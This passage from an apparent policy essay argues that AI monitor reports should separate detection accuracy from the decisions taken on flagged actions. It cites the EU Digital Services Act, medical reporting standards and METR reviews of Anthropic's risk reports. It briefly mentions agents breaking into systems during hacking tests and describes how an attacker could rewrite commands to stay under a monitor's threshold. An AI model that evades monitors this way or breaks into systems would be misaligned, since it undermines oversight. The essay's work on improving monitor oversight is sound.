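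Companies also choose much of what outsiders learn. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, is quoted in Bot Mutiny. He found Anthropic's disclosure encouraging but said it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic describes its October cases as those it had identified "to date".

Hindsight makes the right decision look easier than it was. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) reports that Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told the committee that the company was questioning its judgements "with the benefit of hindsight and new information". Mulligan had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is fair. The staff report doesn't give the number of other alerts that Target's team received that week. Ignoring the FireEye alerts was careless if there were only ten others, but if there were ten thousand under the same generic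 name, almost any team would have missed FireEye's, and the fault lay with whoever decided to send them all to people.

Even a careful count of incidents doesn't give a useful rate without a suitable denominator. Anthropic's first scan found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The wider scan found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower mainly because the wider scan added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. Neither rate can be used to predict how often a customer's agent would break into a system, because the models involved were taking hacking tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released models.

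## Reporting detection and disposition separately

Regulators and medical journals already have rules for reporting on detectors and on the decisions that follow. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires a platform that removes or restricts a user's post to explain why. Under Article 17, the platform must disclose in the explanation whether it used automated means to find the post and whether it used them to make the decision. Article 24 requires platforms to send these explanations to a public European Commission database, which has one field for whether detection was automated and another for whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated.

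The two fields can vary independently. A classifier may find a post that a moderator then removes, or a user may report a post that software removes. If a platform stops asking moderators to confirm what its classifier finds, only the second field changes. An AI company could attach the same two fields to every blocked action, with an extra value for blocks that happen without any detection, such as when a monitor times out.

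Article 15 requires platforms to report each year on the moderation they do on their own initiative, broken down by detection method and type of restriction, and to give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report accuracy separately for each official EU language. An AI company could similarly report accuracy for each kind of harm, since a monitor that is good at spotting deletions may be poor at spotting leaks.

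The Act leaves gaps that an AI report would have to fill. Article 15 doesn't define the error rate, so a platform could use the share of its removals that it reversed after a complaint. That is a rough measure of precision, and it leaves out mistaken removals that users never complained about. The database also contains only posts that a platform acted on, so nobody can use it to calculate recall.

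### Accuracy and net benefit in medicine

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt et al., 2015) lists 30 items that a study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report, and many apply directly to AI monitors. They include the test's cutoff, the reason for it, and whether researchers fixed it beforehand or chose it after seeing the results. Other items cover whether the people who made the definitive diagnosis knew the test result, and how the study handled missing or unclear results. The list also includes a table of test results against diagnoses and confidence intervals for the accuracy estimates.

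The item on cutoffs matters because a cutoff usually looks best on the data used to choose it. Kudum and colleagues turned their second model's score into WARNING or CLEAR, using the cutoff that worked best on one set of 160 patches. On that set, the model warned about 51% of failing patches and 28% of passing ones. With the same cutoff on a second set of 160, the figures were 49% and 44%, barely better than guessing. On the 400 test patches they were 55% and 35%, so the first set's results alone would have made the detector look better than it was.

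Missing results can matter even more. Gemini-3-Flash returned malformed answers in 153 of the comparisons that Weng and colleagues used to test equivalent rewrites. Excluding these gives an excess flip rate of 7.6%, while counting each one as a flip gives 26.6%. A company that reports on a deployed monitor faces the same choice with timeouts and should publish their number so that readers can calculate the rate both ways.

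STARD is mainly about the accuracy of a test, so a study can follow it fully and reveal little about whether using the test helps patients. Vickers and Elkin addressed this in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, gives credit for correct flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

net benefit = (correct flags / n) − (false alarms / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of items and p is the lowest probability at which the user would act. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms would act once the probability reaches about 1%, so each false alarm subtracts a hundredth as much as a correct flag adds. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of p, alongside the net benefit of acting on every item and of acting on none.

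The table applies this to automatic blocking in the example of 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. It compares the original monitor, which has a d′ of 3, with a better one that has a d′ of 3.3. Net benefit is per 100,000 actions, and each monitor uses the best threshold for each row.

| How many false alarms a miss is worth | Block everything | Block nothing | Original monitor | Better monitor |
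|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 90 |
| 100 | −899 | 0 | 65 | 74 |
| 10 | −9,890 | 0 | 37 | 48 |

In the middle row, the original monitor blocks 77 harmful actions and about 1,170 harmless ones, which is as good as blocking 65 harmful actions with no false alarms. A customer who cares less about misses than the company does can read the bottom row instead. The company can therefore publish before settling how to weigh misses against false alarms, but it still has to assume a base rate. Because the base rate is usually uncertain, the company should publish the curve for two or three plausible base rates.

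### What AI developers and researchers already report

Kudum and colleagues recommend three reports for AI reviewers, including their own test of whether probabilities shift when only the policy changes. Another report gives the error of each component's probabilities alone and of the combination. For GPT-5.5, adding the second model improved the Brier score only from 0.2216 to 0.2199, which could be chance. The combined figure alone would not have shown how little the second model contributed.

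The remaining report applies the decision rule in code and gives the share of patches accepted and the loss over a range of penalties. This is close to a decision curve with the acceptance rate added. The acceptance rate is useful because a loss of 1 per issue can come from a system that rejects everything, as the paper's system did at 10:1, or from one whose good approvals happen to offset its bad ones.

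The Judge Card that Weng and colleagues propose records a judge's stability scores, the model version, the audit date, the number of reruns and how the software reads the judge's answers. These details should stay out of the judge's prompt. When they added version numbers, timestamps and similar details to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of these changes were ordinary variation between runs, especially for GPT-5.4-mini, whose verdicts changed most often.

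Some companies already partly separate the two. Trębacz and colleagues label each of their figures for Auto-review as "usability" or "safety", which roughly matches the division between disposition and detection. OpenAI also tracks the delay that reviews add, how often users override the reviewer and which commands it flags most, but they give no figures for these. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate sections on evaluations of its offline monitoring and on "blocking interventions", which include sandboxes and blocking classifiers. Sandboxes don't detect anything, but blocking classifiers do, so their error rates should be reported with those of the other monitors.

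### A report in two tables

Suppose the system in the example holds every action that reaches the threshold until a reviewer approves or rejects it. The reviewers have 40 hours and, as in the earlier example, recognise 90% of the harmful actions when they have 185 actions to read, but only 50% when they have 2,357.

The first column of each table describes the system today, with a threshold of 2. In the second, the team has raised the threshold to 3 and kept the same monitor. In the third, the team has installed the monitor with a d′ of 3.3 and reset the threshold so that reviewers get as many actions as before. This monitor also scores everything higher, averaging 1 for harmless actions and 4.3 for harmful ones. The recall, volume and precision figures are calculated from the bell curves, and the rest are invented.

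**Detection**

| | Today | Threshold raised | Better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor version | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Coverage of agents' actions | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Test set | 400 planted harmful actions, 20,000 harmless ones from real traffic | Same | Same |
| Who labelled it | Two people who did not see the scores | Same | Same |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Recall at a 2.3% false positive rate (95% interval) | 84% (80–87%) | 84% (80–87%) | 90% (87–93%) |
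| Recall at a 0.14% false positive rate (95% interval) | 50% (45–55%) | 50% (45–55%) | 62% (57–66%) |
| Calibration: harmful share of actions rated 2–10% likely to be harmful | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Verdicts that change when the policy is reworded, beyond identical reruns | 2% | 2% | 3% |

**Disposition**

| | Today | Threshold raised | Better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for holding an action | 2 | 3 | 3 |
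| Actions held | 2,357 | 185 | 2,357 |
| Reviewers' time per action | 1 minute | 13 minutes | 1 minute |
| Median wait for a decision | 3 hours | 20 minutes | 3 hours |
| Precision of what reviewers saw | 3.6% | 27% | 3.8% |
| Rejections that users overrode | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Harmless actions held up | 2,273 | 135 | 2,267 |
| Harmful actions stopped (of 100) | 42 | 45 | 45 |

A real report would also print the whole ROC curve, and it would have to estimate the number of harmful actions from audits.

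Raising the threshold changes every line in the disposition table and none in the detection table. Switching to the better monitor changes the version, the area under the curve, both recall figures and the stability line in the detection table. In the disposition table, volume, waiting time and overrides stay the same, precision barely changes, and the system stops three more harmful actions.

The threshold rises from 2 to 3 in both cases, but a 3 on the new monitor's scale corresponds to a 2 on the old one. A threshold is therefore uninformative unless the report also gives the monitor's version and the number of actions that reach the threshold.

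The new monitor is also slightly worse on one measure, because rewording the policy changes 3% of its verdicts, compared with 2% for the old monitor. If the difference is real, the team should retest the new monitor more carefully whenever someone edits the rules.

Raising the threshold makes the calibration line harder to fill in, because reviewers no longer see most of the actions rated 2–10%. The team would have to use audits or print the old figure with its date.

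Coverage needs its own line because it can change the number of detections even if the monitor and threshold stay the same. When Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, any rise in incidents found could have come from the extra traffic. Without a coverage line, readers might attribute such a rise to a better monitor or worse agents.

### When one figure is enough

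The system stops 42% of harmful actions today. Giving reviewers more time would raise that share to 45%, and so would a better detector. A reader couldn't tell from the share alone which change had been made.

The difference matters for what the team does next. The first gain would shrink if traffic grew and reviewers had to hurry again. The second would remain useful if the company replaced review with automatic blocking. With 135 wrong blocks each, the old monitor would stop 50 harmful actions and the new one 62. The team could also combine the two changes. With the new monitor and a threshold of 4, reviewers would get 197 actions, 62 of them harmful, and would stop about 56 of those if they still recognised 90%. A team that knew only that two experiments had each produced 45% would have little reason to expect this result from combining them.

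One objection to separate reports is that users care about outcomes, and for some decisions this is right. A manager deciding whether to let agents work on a production database usually can't change the monitor or its threshold. The manager needs to know how much harm will get through and how much work the system will interrupt, and the area under an ROC curve doesn't measure either.

But the outcome figure has to cover all the agents' actions, including the 20% that the monitor in the example doesn't see. If those are harmful as often as the ones it sees, the system stops 36% of harmful actions, not 45%. The report also has to give the amount of interrupted work, since a system that blocked every action would stop 100% of harmful ones.

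A buyer comparing two products can use the share of attacks each one stopped, if both faced the same attacks and interrupted about the same amount of harmless work. Anyone who plans to change the settings needs the detection table, because the share of attacks stopped applies only to the threshold and reviewers used in the test.

### The work of separate reports

Producing two tables takes more work than producing one headline figure, but a system that stores its scores and decisions can fill in most of the disposition table automatically. Labelling test cases takes the most work, and any sound claim about recall requires it anyway. The team has to repeat the labelling only when the monitor, its inputs or the agents' work changes.

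The Digital Services Act exempts most micro and small enterprises from its yearly reports. A small company that buys an AI monitor could likewise take the ROC curve and stability figures from the supplier. The company would still have to measure coverage and calibration itself, because both depend on its own traffic.

### Secrecy and outside assessors

A more serious objection is that published thresholds may help someone evade the monitor. A threshold is of little use to an attacker who can't see the scores, because knowing that a system blocks at 80 doesn't reveal which wording of a command would score 79. It becomes useful if the attacker can run the same monitor and rewrite the command until the score is low enough. Lists of actions that never reach the monitor and examples of harm it missed are more dangerous, because an attacker can use them without seeing any scores. Recall at a stated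 false positive rate might help someone choose which product to attack, but it doesn't help them evade the monitor.

Most lines in the two tables are therefore safe to publish, and the company can show the others to an outside assessor. The Digital Services Act has a similar arrangement for the largest platforms' risk assessments and audit reports. A platform may leave out information that would create significant security vulnerabilities, but it has to send regulators the complete version and its reasons for the omission.

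In an example from AI, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed the internal version of the section on misalignment, the possibility that Anthropic's models pursue goals it didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

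That last finding is a good argument for outside assessors, because anyone who read only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring. The assessors also explained that they agreed the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that they gave less weight to the safeguards or to alignment training. Without that explanation, readers could have mistaken METR's agreement for an endorsement of the monitors. If the next models are more capable, the main reason for agreeing will be weaker even if the monitors stay the same.

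The assessors describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's report. They could check whether its evidence supported its conclusions, but they couldn't rescore a sample of actions, relabel test cases or search the logs for harm that the monitors had missed. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. To verify the detection table in the example, an assessor would need the stored scores, the 400 planted cases and a random sample of actions that the monitor had passed.

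Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the assessors didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication. But the public can't see the examples that made the assessors doubt the monitoring, so readers have to trust the assessors' judgement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the companies also need the evidence to contribute much, and they have less to gain from fast development. Published evidence also lets others judge the assessors, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and says that METR itself left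 its prompts out of a recent incident report.

The details matter because assessors sometimes find errors that a summary would hide. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, largely because of later evidence from elsewhere, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Counting a monitor's timeouts as harmless actions would be the same kind of mistake.

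Greater access for assessors doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. The assessment was about the pace of research, and evidence on that topic may be more commercially valuable than a monitor's error rates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside four companies, was more open. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

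In the October assessment, METR was allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An assessor could do the same for an AI monitor, marking each withheld line and stating whether the conclusions depend on it. Assessors can also examine whether a company has withheld too much, as METR did in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In the example, the company could publish its 80% coverage and keep secret which actions make up the other 20%. The assessor would see all of those actions and could report whether any were as dangerous as deleting a production database.
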